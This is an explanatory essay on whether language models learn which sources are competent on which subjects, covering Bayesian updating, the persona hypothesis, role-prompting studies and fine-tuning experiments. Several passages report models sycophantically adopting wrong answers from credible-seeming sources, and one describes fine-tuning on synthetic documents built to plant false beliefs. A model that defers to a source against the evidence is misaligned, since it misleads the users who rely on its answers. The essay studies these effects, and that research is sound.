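# Do Language Models Learn Which Sources Are Competent on Which Questions?

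## What it means to trust a source on one question and not another

Source competence is the tendency of a person, publication or website to be right about a given subject, and it usually varies from one subject to another. Suppose a physician says in one conversation that a common antibiotic strengthens the effect of a blood thinner and that a spoken promise to sell a house binds the seller. The physician has the same title and sounds equally confident both times, but a sensible listener gives the first claim more weight, because practicing medicine requires knowledge of drugs and hardly any of contracts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, constantly process both kinds of claim, first in their training text and later in the documents and messages that users supply. Researchers have only begun to test whether the models learn the difference and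 whether it shows in their answers.

A source is whoever or whatever a claim comes from, such as a person, a news outlet, a website or a single document. Testimony is any claim, in or out of court, that someone makes without giving the evidence for it. *Epistemology of Testimony*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes testimony as something that "happens whenever one person tells something to someone else". It also describes how a careful listener might reason that a speaker is probably right because that speaker, or people like them, have generally been right about similar things.

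It matters what counts as "things like this". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* credits the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker with an objection to any theory that treats testimony as one uniform category. Your friends are probably very reliable about their own taste in music and less reliable about politics, so it makes little sense to ask how reliable testimony is without saying what it is about.

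The table gives an example, with invented figures for the probability that each source is right on a question in each field.

| Source | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Contract lawyer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| General newspaper | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

General reliability, shown in the last column, is how often a source is right across all subjects. Domain competence, shown in a single cell, is how often the source is right in one field. All three sources have the same general reliability, so a reader who had learned only the averages could not tell them apart. The average also depends on which questions people ask. The 0.7 assumes equal numbers of medical and legal questions, but a physician who answers nine medical questions for every legal one will have an overall record of 0.86 without knowing any more law.

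### How far a claim should move a listener

Bayes' rule, which describes how new evidence should change a probability, converts a cell of the table into an amount of trust. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) states the rule in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

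Here the evidence is the bare fact that the source made the claim. Take a yes-or-no question and a source that is right with probability q and errs equally in both directions. If the claim is true, the source affirms it with probability q. If it is false, the source affirms it with probability 1 − q. So:

posterior odds = prior odds × q / (1 − q)

Suppose the listener initially gives each of the physician's two claims a probability of 0.30, or odds of 0.43. For the drug claim, q is 0.9 and the multiplier is 9, so the odds rise to 3.86, a probability of about 0.79. For the contract claim, q is 0.5 and the multiplier is 1, so the probability stays at 0.30. The physician's word carries no information about the contract claim. It would be a reason to doubt the claim only if the physician were wrong on such questions more often than right.

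A listener who uses the physician's average of 0.7 multiplies the odds by 7/3 in both cases and arrives at 0.50 for each claim, which is too little trust in medicine and too much in law. The error in law grows if the average comes from a record made up mostly of medical questions. With the 0.86 from the nine-to-one mix, the listener would put the contract claim at 0.72, even though the physician does no better than chance on contracts.

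The rule applies once to each independent report, so merely repeating a claim should not change the listener's belief again. An accuracy of 0.5 is neutral only on yes-or-no questions. On a four-option question, with errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, a source that is right half the time triples the odds of its answer against any one of the other options. This affects how to interpret the experiments, many of which use multiple-choice questions.

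It also matches one side of a philosophical dispute. Some philosophers hold that an authority's word should replace the listener's other reasons, a position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls preemption. On that view, the listener would presumably discard the 0.30 and adopt 0.9 on the drug. Opponents reply that preemption would justify believing an otherwise reliable pastor who says women are inherently inferior to men. They think the authority's word should be added to the other reasons, as the updating rule does.

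Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, turned the same arithmetic into a test for language models. A source contradicts the model's answer and states its own probability of being right, r. The model should switch only if r exceeds the strength of its original answer, p. A source with r = 0.75 should therefore overturn an answer that the model holds at 0.70 and leave alone one that it holds at 0.80. (The listener above leans 0.70 against both of the physician's claims. The medical figure of 0.9 clears that bar, the legal figure of 0.5 does not, and the average lands exactly on it.)

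Some of Yang and Yeung's test items describe a source whose prestige conflicts with its stated accuracy, such as a senior expert whose audited accuracy "on cases like this" is 50 per cent. Before they trained it further, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, made the right decision on 64 per cent of the main test but kept its answer against the prestigious but uninformative expert only 44 per cent of the time. These items come close to testing domain competence, since the accuracy concerns similar cases, but the prompt states that accuracy, whereas a model that reads only "a physician says" has to estimate it from what it has learned.

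Nobody has a full record of how reliable real sources are on each question. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* that Drugs.com deserves more trust on drugs than on movies, and that claim-by-claim ratings of sources do not exist at scale. They used only news sites, which cover many topics, and gave each one a single score. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of which sources models prefer when documents conflict, likewise notes that NASA may have special authority on the moon landing.

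Other experiments vary seniority within a field. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), the person endorsing an answer ranges from medical student to board-certified physician on medical questions, and from first-year law student to senior counsel on legal ones. Models followed the senior figures more, including when the endorsed answer was wrong. These comparisons don't show how a physician's endorsement would affect a model's answer to a legal question.

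### Where in training a model could learn this

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets the weights by having the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in a huge corpus and adjusting them to reduce its errors. The corpus includes both textbooks and forum arguments, mostly without any note on who was right. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, and researchers like it because they can control exactly which claims the model sees and from whom. Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It usually combines fine-tuning on example answers with preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely to produce the better-rated of two answers. After training, the weights no longer change, and a prompt affects only its own conversation.

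A model could learn who is competent on what at any of these stages, and tests on a finished assistant rarely show which. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) found that models weigh spiritual and scientific testimony by different standards and offers two explanations. One is that in pretraining text, technical vocabulary appears with scientists and spiritual vocabulary with religious speakers. The other is that in post-training, developers often tune assistants to be respectful about faith and strict about science. Guan suggests comparing versions of the same model from before and after post-training to help tell the two explanations apart.

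Later training can also remove a model's ability to tell reliable sources from uninformative ones. Yang and Yeung's model could partly do this before further training, when it accepted a reliable source 67 per cent of the time and rejected an uninformative one 52 per cent of the time. Yang and Yeung then trained it on preferences that did not depend on whether the source was reliable. At the setting that most rewarded accepting testimony, the model accepted the reliable source 97 per cent of the time and never rejected the uninformative one.

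### Three things a model might do with a speaker

A model might predict what a speaker would say. Pretraining rewards something close to this, since the next word of a document depends on who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model predicting text can infer and represent properties of its likely author, including beliefs and goals. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) adds that speakers fall into clusters, or personas, with shared features. For example, it places the BBC and the New York Times close together because they have similar beliefs and writing styles. A model with this ability could convincingly continue the physician's remarks on both drugs and contracts, including the physician's errors.

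Or a model might internalise some sources' claims more than others'. To internalise a claim is to absorb it in training and later answer as if it were true. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". A model has internalised this claim to the extent that it suggests travelling to Rome when a user asks how to get to the tower. In the physician's case, a model sensitive to domain would internalise the claim about the antibiotic more readily than the claim about the house, even though both were attributed to the physician.

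Finally, a model might change its answer when the prompt identifies who made a claim, and recent models plainly do. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option more often when the source looked more credible and when it had a better stated record on "previous questions". The prompt did not specify what those questions were about, so the record describes general reliability.

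How often a model adopts a suggested answer is also separate from how much it distinguishes between sources. In a further comparison, which included cases where the suggested answer was right, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78 per cent of the time and a credible source's 98 per cent of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21 and 27 per cent. Opus looks more cautious, but the gap between its rates for a credible source and a user is much smaller, at 6 percentage points compared with Sonnet's 20.

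A model can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. In particular, it can predict what a source will say without endorsing it. A model that imitates a flat-earther perfectly has learned a lot about flat-earthers, but may still answer geography questions correctly. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, examined models playing characters such as Aristotle, who believed the Earth was at the centre of the universe. They used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to check what the model represented as true. Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning changed what the model said in character but left that representation mostly unchanged. Some other kinds of training did shift it.

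A model that responds to a named source in a prompt does not necessarily learn more from that source in training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on tens of thousands of synthetic documents asserting falsehoods, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They then rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous and credible, fictional, or absent, which made no clear difference to how far the model took up the false claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find an effect of source on internalisation, in a much smaller model, but their sources were arbitrary codes with a record of accuracy from earlier in the fine-tuning. The institutions in Slocum's documents had reputations but no such record. So a model may well be able to learn to favour a source during training without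 favouring every respectable name it comes across.

Even within a single conversation, a model can judge a source fairly well without acting on that judgement. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each news outlet before reconsidering an answer, the ratings correlated moderately (0.41) with an established reliability score, but the size of the models' revisions correlated only 0.089 with it. *Represented but misread* (2026) suggests one reason for gaps of this general kind. It argues that post-training leaves most of what a model represents intact but changes how the model uses it to produce an answer. If that is right, researchers who find source information inside a model with a probe cannot conclude that its answers use it, nor can they conclude that the information is missing because the answers ignore the source.

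For the physician, the most important gap is between fields. Guan gave six models a log in which one villager had forecast the river level correctly in 18 weeks out of 20 and another in only 10. All six used the record to judge new river forecasts. Five also gave the better forecaster more credence on the natural causes of other local events, by 18 to 30 points on a 100-point scale. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, favoured that villager by 15.5 points on the river but by only 3.3 on the other causes. Preschool children also expect a specialist's knowledge to have limits, but it is harder to say how far beyond the river a record of river forecasts should justify trust, and Guan's village has no true causes to check the answer against.

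## How mixed text could teach a model who is right about what

Pretraining rewards a model for recognising who is writing, and even unsigned text is full of clues, such as vocabulary, spelling and the other claims on the page. An invented case gives an idea of the size of this incentive. Suppose that half of the people who answer a certain drug question online have medical training, and that 90 per cent of them answer yes, against 30 per cent of everyone else. A model that can't tell the two groups apart can do no better than give "yes" its overall frequency, 60 per cent. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is then 0.97 bits per answer. A model that recognises the group from the writing can predict 90 or 30 per cent as appropriate, which cuts the loss to 0.68 bits. When the clues leave some doubt, the best prediction is an average over the possible speakers:

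P(next word | text) = sum over speakers of P(speaker | text) × P(next word | speaker, text)

This calculation depends on the subject, but not on whether "yes" is the right answer. If medical training has no effect on what people write about contracts, recognising it doesn't improve predictions there. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for learning something like the earlier table of physicians, lawyers and newspapers, with a row for each kind of speaker and a column for each field. But the cells would hold what those speakers tend to say, and the model would also need the right answers to work out how often they are right.

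Andreas built a small demonstration around an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes another, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and no byline. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles, each ten statements long, and then had it write its own. Although the encyclopedia contradicted itself, 31 per cent of the network's articles fitted an author of the first type and 33 per cent an author of the second, close to those types' shares of the training text. Halfway through an article, a probe on the network's internal activity identified the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy.

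No author in this encyclopedia was right or wrong, so the network could learn only who believed what. Larger models sometimes go further. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat, a physicist, watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber, and the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the story said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first and added that this was incorrect. The model distinguished what a speaker would say from what is true, and linked the difference to the speaker's background. But this is a single hand-picked example from 2022, and the background is only familiarity with one experiment.

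Andreas also discusses results from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Language models answered truthfully 38 per cent of the time with an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. The prompt didn't state Professor Smith's field, so the gain concerns general reliability rather than expertise in a particular subject.

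### From who is writing to who is right

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues developed this idea into what they call the persona hypothesis. In their example, the web contains both a statement from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that most studies suggest COVID vaccines are safe and a claim from the conspiracy site InfoWars that contaminants in the vaccines can trigger cancer. A model that learned only how often each claim appears would be right only when the more common claim is true. Yet other researchers had found that they could often tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, although nobody had labelled the training text as true or false.

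Joshi and colleagues suggest that truthful sources also share other features, such as writing formally and agreeing on certain facts. A model that predicts text well would group such sources into a persona. It could then expect a writer it had placed in that group to be right even on a subject where it had never read them. Since no source is right about everything, the persona has to connect sources that are truthful in different fields. If the hypothesis is right, a model can learn a truthful persona only when the truthful sources in its training data have features in common.

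This account of competence explains how trust could spread from one subject to another, but not where it should stop, which is the problem with the physician. A model that put physicians, contract lawyers and good newspapers into one truthful group would have learned that they are generally reliable, but not how each one's reliability varies by subject.

The first evidence came from Alpaca, a small open chatbot released in 2023. Joshi and colleagues gave it TruthfulQA questions, recorded its internal activity while it processed each one, and trained a probe to predict from that activity whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The probe scored about 65 per cent on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. It did no better than chance on the fixed instruction before the question, and improved as Alpaca read more of the question. So the wording of a question carried some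 information about whether the answer would be truthful. Joshi and colleagues think the probe probably picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80 per cent of the questions and tested it on the remaining 164, which concerned unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 74 per cent of its answers truthful, up from 39 per cent before fine-tuning. Human raters were stricter but saw a similar improvement, from 32 to 58 per cent. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers instead lowered the automatic judge's figure to 10 per cent. Practice at answering questions does not explain the gain, because fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary trivia or search queries left Alpaca no more truthful.

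In another version, the researchers left every question on economics, health, law and eight other specialist fields out of the training data, and truthfulness in those fields still improved almost as much as when they trained on everything. Alpaca can't have learned any medicine or law from this training, so it seems to have had a general tendency towards truthful or untruthful answers, which the fine-tuning shifted in all fields.

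Part of the gain may also come simply from the model learning to answer "no" more often, which can improve its score because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. On 83 questions about misconceptions from a different benchmark, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error of about 11 points. Untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31 per cent. Outside TruthfulQA, the experiment therefore gave much stronger evidence that training can make a model less truthful than that it can make a model more truthful.

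### A world of arithmetic

Nobody can rerun Alpaca's pretraining with the truthful sources scattered, so these results can't show that a truthful persona in the training text caused them. To test the cause directly, Joshi and colleagues wrote a corpus of equations. Each line names an agent, followed by an equation of the form "x op y = z", where "op" is one of several invented operators. Every operator has two meanings, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. If the true meaning is addition and the false one subtraction, an agent who writes "3 op 2 = 5" is being truthful, and one who writes "3 op 2 = 1" is not.

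The probability that an agent uses the true meaning of an operator is written p(agent, op). It lies between 0.8 and 1 for a truthful agent and between 0 and 0.2 for an untruthful one, so both kinds are occasionally inconsistent. If each operator stands for a field, this probability represents the agent's competence in that field. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict these lines symbol by symbol. The four-layer model started from scratch, so everything it learned about the agents came from the equations.

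They created two kinds of world. In one, which might be called the generalist world, some agents are truthful on every operator and others on none. In the other, the specialist world, every fully observed agent is truthful on some operators and untruthful on others, and these agents' strengths have little or no overlap.

One experiment used four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. A probe read the transformer's internal activity at the equals sign and predicted whether the next answer would be truthful. The researchers trained the probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half. It scored higher in the generalist world than in the specialist world at every number of operators, and its scores in the specialist world varied widely from run to run.

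The transformer in the specialist world may still have learned which agents were right on which operators. Its training data covered every agent on every operator, and learning each agent's habits on each operator would have reduced its loss. The probe tested for a single signal of truthfulness that works for all operators, and such a signal does little to help predict the next symbol when no agent is truthful on every operator.

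A further experiment tested what the transformer would predict for an agent on an operator that agent had never used in the data. There were seven agents, A to G, and four operators. In the data, A, B and C used all four operators, but D, E, F and G used only the first three. The table shows the agents that matter most for the result.

| Agent | World | op1 | op2 | op3 | op4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
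| A and B | Generalist | truthful | truthful | truthful | truthful |
| C | Generalist | untruthful | untruthful | untruthful | untruthful |
| A | Specialist | truthful | truthful | untruthful | untruthful |
| D | Both | untruthful | untruthful | untruthful | never seen |
| G | Both | truthful | truthful | truthful | never seen |

In the generalist world, the transformer predicted that G would use the true meaning of the fourth operator and D the false one, with little variation over ten runs. In the specialist world, its predictions showed no clear pattern. They even leaned towards the false meaning for G, although G had always been truthful in the training data. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to A, the fully observed agent most like G. Both were truthful on the first two operators, but A was untruthful on the fourth.

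The specialist world is closer to the physician's situation, so it is tempting to conclude that models can't learn competence field by field from mixed text. The experiment doesn't support that. In a world of specialists, a good record on three operators really is poor evidence about a fourth, just as a physician's record on drugs, doses and diagnoses is poor evidence about contracts. A transformer that extended G's truthfulness to the fourth operator would have been making the very mistake that a reader of physicians should avoid. (Borrowing the answer from A, on the strength of two shared operators, is not obviously better.)

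Real text contains thousands of physicians who tend to be right about the same things, and medical questions resemble one another. A model could therefore expect an unfamiliar physician to be right about an unfamiliar drug because other physicians are right about similar drugs. The specialist experiment had no equivalent of a profession. Only three agents appeared on all four operators, each with different strengths, and the researchers designed the operators to be unrelated. A fairer test would include a group of agents who are all truthful on one family of operators and untruthful on another, then show the transformer a new member of the group with one operator from each family withheld. If the transformer expected the newcomer to be truthful on one withheld operator and untruthful on the other, it would have learned a persona that is truthful in a particular field. Joshi and colleagues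 did not run this test, but their Alpaca probe worked better on some topics than on others, and they suggest on that basis that real text may contain much smaller clusters of truthful agents.

Here "truthful" means using the meaning of each operator that the researchers had chosen at random to be true, and the transformer couldn't tell from the equations which meaning that was. It could learn that A and B behave alike and that C behaves differently, but not which of them was right. In real text a model would need some further clue. Joshi and colleagues mention fact-checking websites, which label some claims as true or false and could help a model tell the groups apart. Real text is also harder because it often doesn't name the speaker, whereas every equation came with its agent's name. Later fine-tuning experiments with tagged sources share this simplification.

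The arithmetic experiment also offers a hint about how a model might use a persona it has learned. In the generalist world, Joshi and colleagues trained one probe to predict the true answer and another to predict the false one, both at the equals sign, before the transformer had written anything. On the withheld operator, the probes identified the digit that distinguished the true answer 92 to 100 per cent of the time and the one that distinguished the false answer 79 to 96 per cent of the time. Comparison probes for the answers to an unrelated operator managed at most 48 per cent. Apparently the transformer computed both answers and then output the one that suited the agent. This experiment can't establish whether large models do the same. If they do, fine-tuning could make a model more truthful by changing which answer it gives, without teaching it any new facts, which would fit the Alpaca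 results.

### What sounds true and what is true

Some of the features that real truthful sources share are probably superficial. A formal tone and confident, textbook-like sentences often go with accuracy, and are much easier to recognise than accuracy itself. A model that relied on them would trust the physician's remark about the house sale as much as the one about the antibiotic if both sounded equally professional.

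Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested how well models separate what is true from what sounds true during pretraining. They mainly used OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. The prompt began with obvious claims labelled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. In these examples, what sounds true is true, so a model could get every label right by following either. In the test claims, the two conflicted. For example, silver conducts electricity better than copper, though many people would doubt it, and it is a common misconception that frogs are reptiles. The test had 287 surprising truths and 277 items on misconceptions, and Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities that each snapshot gave to "true" and "false".

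The pretraining snapshots switched repeatedly between following what is true and following what merely sounds true, rather than getting steadily better at recognising truth. General weakness or noise is an unlikely cause, because performance on ten standard datasets stayed stable over pretraining, and a single further training step hardly changed the results. Wen and colleagues propose that a model contains both shallow and deeper ways of answering, which compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which one prevails. A small arithmetic test gives this some support, because choosing the training text made the model settle on one way or the other, but they didn't try this with the truth test.

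The claims in the truth test have no speakers, so the test measures neither general reliability nor domain competence. Its results do make one version of the persona hypothesis less plausible. In that version, a model gradually learns to tell true claims from false ones reliably by noticing which claims appear together, then uses that ability to judge the people who make them. The results also mean that a researcher who examines only one snapshot of a model could misjudge what pretraining teaches.

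Wen and colleagues also ran a test closer to the problem of judging speakers. They gave the model 90 or more questions about a historical figure's life, with answers in the first person, none of which identified the person on its own. Then they asked for the person's name and for further facts, such as the name of the person's doctor, that the model could supply only if it had worked out who was speaking. With facts about Hitler, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gave the right name about 90 per cent of the time from 2 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of training onwards, but its accuracy on the further questions swung between 20 and 95 per cent from one snapshot to the next. Evidently, a model can identify a speaker reliably and still be erratic in applying what it knows about that speaker to a new question. It would have to do the latter to judge the physician on contracts.

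### Answering as a specialist

Finished models allow a more direct test. If pretraining teaches a model what physicians know, a model told to answer as a physician might do better on medicine than one told to answer as a lawyer, and worse on law. Papers on this kind of prompting usually call the assigned role a persona, but it is only an instruction. The test might show whether the model connects that instruction to a cluster of speakers in its training text.

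*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) reports that Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, answered exam questions more accurately when asked to choose as if it were an expert in the question's subject. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. For a computer science question, the expert might be in computer science, in another scientific or technical subject, or in a more distant one such as history. Accuracy was highest for experts in the subject itself, lower for experts in neighbouring subjects and lowest for the rest, and this order held in all four of MMLU's broad subject areas. The matching expert had a large advantage on world religions and human ageing, but little or none on high school macroeconomics, where it scored close to chance.

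They found a much bigger difference in written descriptions. Models described 200 kinds of bird and 196 kinds of car, once as an ornithologist and once as a car mechanic. The researchers removed the names and gave the descriptions to an image-recognition system to match to photographs. With ChatGPT's descriptions, the system was right about twice as often when the expert suited the subject. But ChatGPT's descriptions of cars also worked better when it wrote as a man than as a woman. The models had learned to associate kinds of people with kinds of text, and those associations include stereotypes as well as real differences in knowledge.

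*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) points out that Salewski and colleagues tried neutral roles, such as "average student", but never tested the models without a role. So the right expert role may not have improved the answers at all, and the wrong ones may have made them worse. This is a serious gap for someone who wants better answers from a chatbot, but it matters less for the question of competence, because a model that does worse on law when playing a physician is as informative as one that does better on medicine.

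More seriously, the advantage almost disappears in larger tests. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles, 112 of them occupations, on 2,410 MMLU questions with nine open models. No role did significantly better than giving the model no role. Roles from the same field as the question did beat roles from other fields (their example is a lawyer and a doctor answering legal questions), but by an average of 0.4 percentage points. In the invented table, the physician's accuracy differs by 40 percentage points between medicine and law.

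Often at least one role produced the right answer to a question, and picking the best role every time would have raised accuracy considerably. Zheng and colleagues couldn't find a way to predict which role that would be. They trained a classifier that identified a question's field 78 per cent of the time, then chose the role from that field that had done best on other questions. This and most of their other methods did little better than choosing at random, so a question's field mostly doesn't determine which role helps.

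Roles do affect how models behave. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 roles and, for comparison, 30 wordings of "a helpful assistant". Every model's behaviour varied more across the roles than across the wordings. It is doubtful whether this variation follows what people in those roles know.

*Principled Personas* tested this most directly, with nine open models on 27 sets of questions in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. It compared expert personas from the matching subject, a related subject and an unrelated one. In most cases, they all performed about equally well. On average, each step from unrelated to related to matching raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, for a total of 0.4, the same as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Telling a model irrelevant details, such as its name or favourite colour, lowered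 accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case.

The small advantage of a matching field grew with model size, while the effects of a role's education and degree of specialisation did not. The largest models tested had about 70 billion parameters, so the advantage may be larger in today's leading models, which these experiments did not include. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried telling the models to perform in line with their role's knowledge and to ignore irrelevant details. In the largest models, this reduced the effect of irrelevant details but did not consistently increase the effect of the role's field.

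Expert roles can also make answers less accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, measured accuracy on MMLU at 71.6 per cent with no role, 68.0 per cent with a very short description of an expert and 66.3 per cent with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35 in 36. When given the role of a mathematics expert, it miscounted the outcomes and got the answer wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role makes a model favour following instructions over recalling facts.

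They also compared roles that matched the question with random ones, using open-ended questions and another model to grade the answers. Qwen2.5-7B generally did better with the matching role. But expert roles mainly improved tone and format in this study, so the grader may have been rewarding answers that sounded like an expert's. For two models trained to reason at length, matching the role to the question made almost no difference. Any role improved their answers on reasoning, coding and science, the subjects that dominated their additional training.

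A model could have learned the limits of a profession and still produce these results. A model told to be a lawyer still has all its medical knowledge, and its post-training has taught it to give correct answers, so it may answer an exam question correctly and ignore what a lawyer would be likely to know. Models can imitate ignorance when a role clearly calls for it. Sturgeon and colleagues describe a model that plays Charles Darwin in 1882 and denies any knowledge of DNA. "You are a lawyer", followed by a question about antibiotics, is a much weaker cue, and a user who writes it probably wants the right answer.

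All of these experiments scored the models on whether their answers were correct, and an assistant that always tries to be correct will score the same in every role. To find out what a model has learned about lawyers, researchers could ask it to predict how lawyers would answer medical questions, mistakes included, and then compare its predictions with real lawyers' answers.

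## Fine-tuning tests of whether models learn which source is reliable

Nobody can trace what a model has learned about physicians back to its training documents, but researchers can fine-tune a model on invented sources and control how often each one is right. Two experiments from 2023 used this method to test whether a model can learn how reliable a source is when no document states it, and both found that it can. But each source had a single accuracy rate for all its claims, so the experiments tested general reliability, not domain competence.

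Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, that disagreed about what each chatbot does. For example, one might report that a chatbot answers in German, and the other that it responds to the name of a country with its calling code. For 40 of the chatbots, the fine-tuning data also contained unattributed descriptions that agreed with one of the two reports and so showed which one was correct. For the other 20, the model saw only the conflicting reports.

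The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3-175B, a 2020 model now mainly of historical interest. They then asked it what each of the 20 chatbots does and counted how often it gave TechNews's version. The table shows averages over five training runs.

| How often TechNews was right about the 40 chatbots | Answers about the other 20 that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
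| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right 75 per cent of the time, GPT-3 followed it 92 per cent of the time. A model that copied the proportions in its training data would have followed it 75 per cent of the time. GPT-3 came close to the best policy for giving a single answer, which is to always follow the more reliable source.

In the last row, which is a control, TechNews had a slight advantage that its record doesn't explain. Its name may be one reason, since a technology publication sounds better informed about chatbots than a business one. That would be a small sign that the model learned something in pretraining about which sources are competent in which domains. But Berglund and colleagues didn't report swapping the names, and with only 20 test chatbots the advantage could easily be chance.

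Counting answers also can't show whether the model had discarded the report it didn't repeat. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) instead measured the probabilities that four open models gave to two conflicting answers to the same question after being fine-tuned on both. The probabilities were nearly equal, for example 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL. Without a conflict, the models gave the answer a probability of 0.60 to 0.66. GPT-3 may likewise have stored both reports about each chatbot and learned which one to repeat.

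The model may not have needed anything like trust to do well on this test. The test questions named no source, and neither did the descriptions that established which source was right. A model could do well by learning that text without a named source usually agrees with TechNews, which is a pattern across documents. The test also required only recall. When Berglund and colleagues tried a version in which the model had to behave as the more reliable source had described, the early results were inconclusive.

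### A record that changes later learning

GPT-3 was trained on the sources' records and the disputed reports in the same run, so the experiment couldn't show whether a good record makes a model learn more from what the source says next. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023, published at ICML 2024) tested this by training in two stages.

They started with 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with meaningless aliases. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, an open research model with 2.8 billion weights, on definitions that link an alias to a name and on questions and answers that use only the alias, such as "What did xyz do?", answered "Queen". Each definition began with a tag, a random six-character string that stood for a source. The definitions and questions were separate documents, so the model could connect them only through its weights.

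| Stage | Tag | Example definition | Questions in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | Answers fit Cleopatra |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Answers don't fit Socrates |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

In the first stage, each tag marked definitions of 1,000 people. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, a definition with the unreliable tag might identify abc as Socrates while the answers placed abc in the UK. The second stage contained only definitions, covering 320 new people per tag. Because this stage had no questions, treating the tags differently did not help the model fit the training data.

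The researchers then asked about the new aliases and scored the answers as if every new definition were true. A model that ignored the tags would have done equally well on both tags' aliases. Over 20 runs, each with fresh tags and aliases, Pythia did slightly better on the aliases that the reliable tag had introduced, and the difference was statistically clear. Pythia's loss on the definitions was almost identical for the two tags, so it had apparently memorised both sets equally well, yet it had internalised the reliable tag's definitions more.

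Krasheninnikov and colleagues use the term implicit meta-learning for ordinary training that also changes how strongly a model learns from later documents. The effect came from training the model to predict text in the usual way, without the specially designed procedure that some earlier methods use to teach models how to learn.

The more direct question "What is the name of xyz?" widened the gap between the two tags. In the second stage, the researchers had also introduced another 320 people with a tag new to Pythia, and it named these people more accurately than those introduced with the reliable tag. A sensible listener would trust an unfamiliar source less than one that has always been right and more than one that has always been wrong. Pythia's results don't follow this order, so the gap between the two familiar tags may come mostly from learned distrust of the unreliable one. Krasheninnikov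 and colleagues couldn't explain this result. When they trained on all the documents in a single stage, accuracy was higher for the reliable tag than for the new one.

In both experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with other training text, whether or not that text was true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could therefore learn to trust conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings if they are widespread enough to support one another.

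### How far the effect depends on the set-up

When each tag was right half the time, Pythia treated them the same. The difference in treatment grew as one tag became more reliable and the other less so. When one tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent, Pythia was more likely to accept a false definition from the reliable tag than a true one from the unreliable tag, even though it had also trained on questions about those same people. Five facts about a person that don't fit Socrates should outweigh even a 95 per cent record, so in this case the learned trust made the model worse at judging individual claims.

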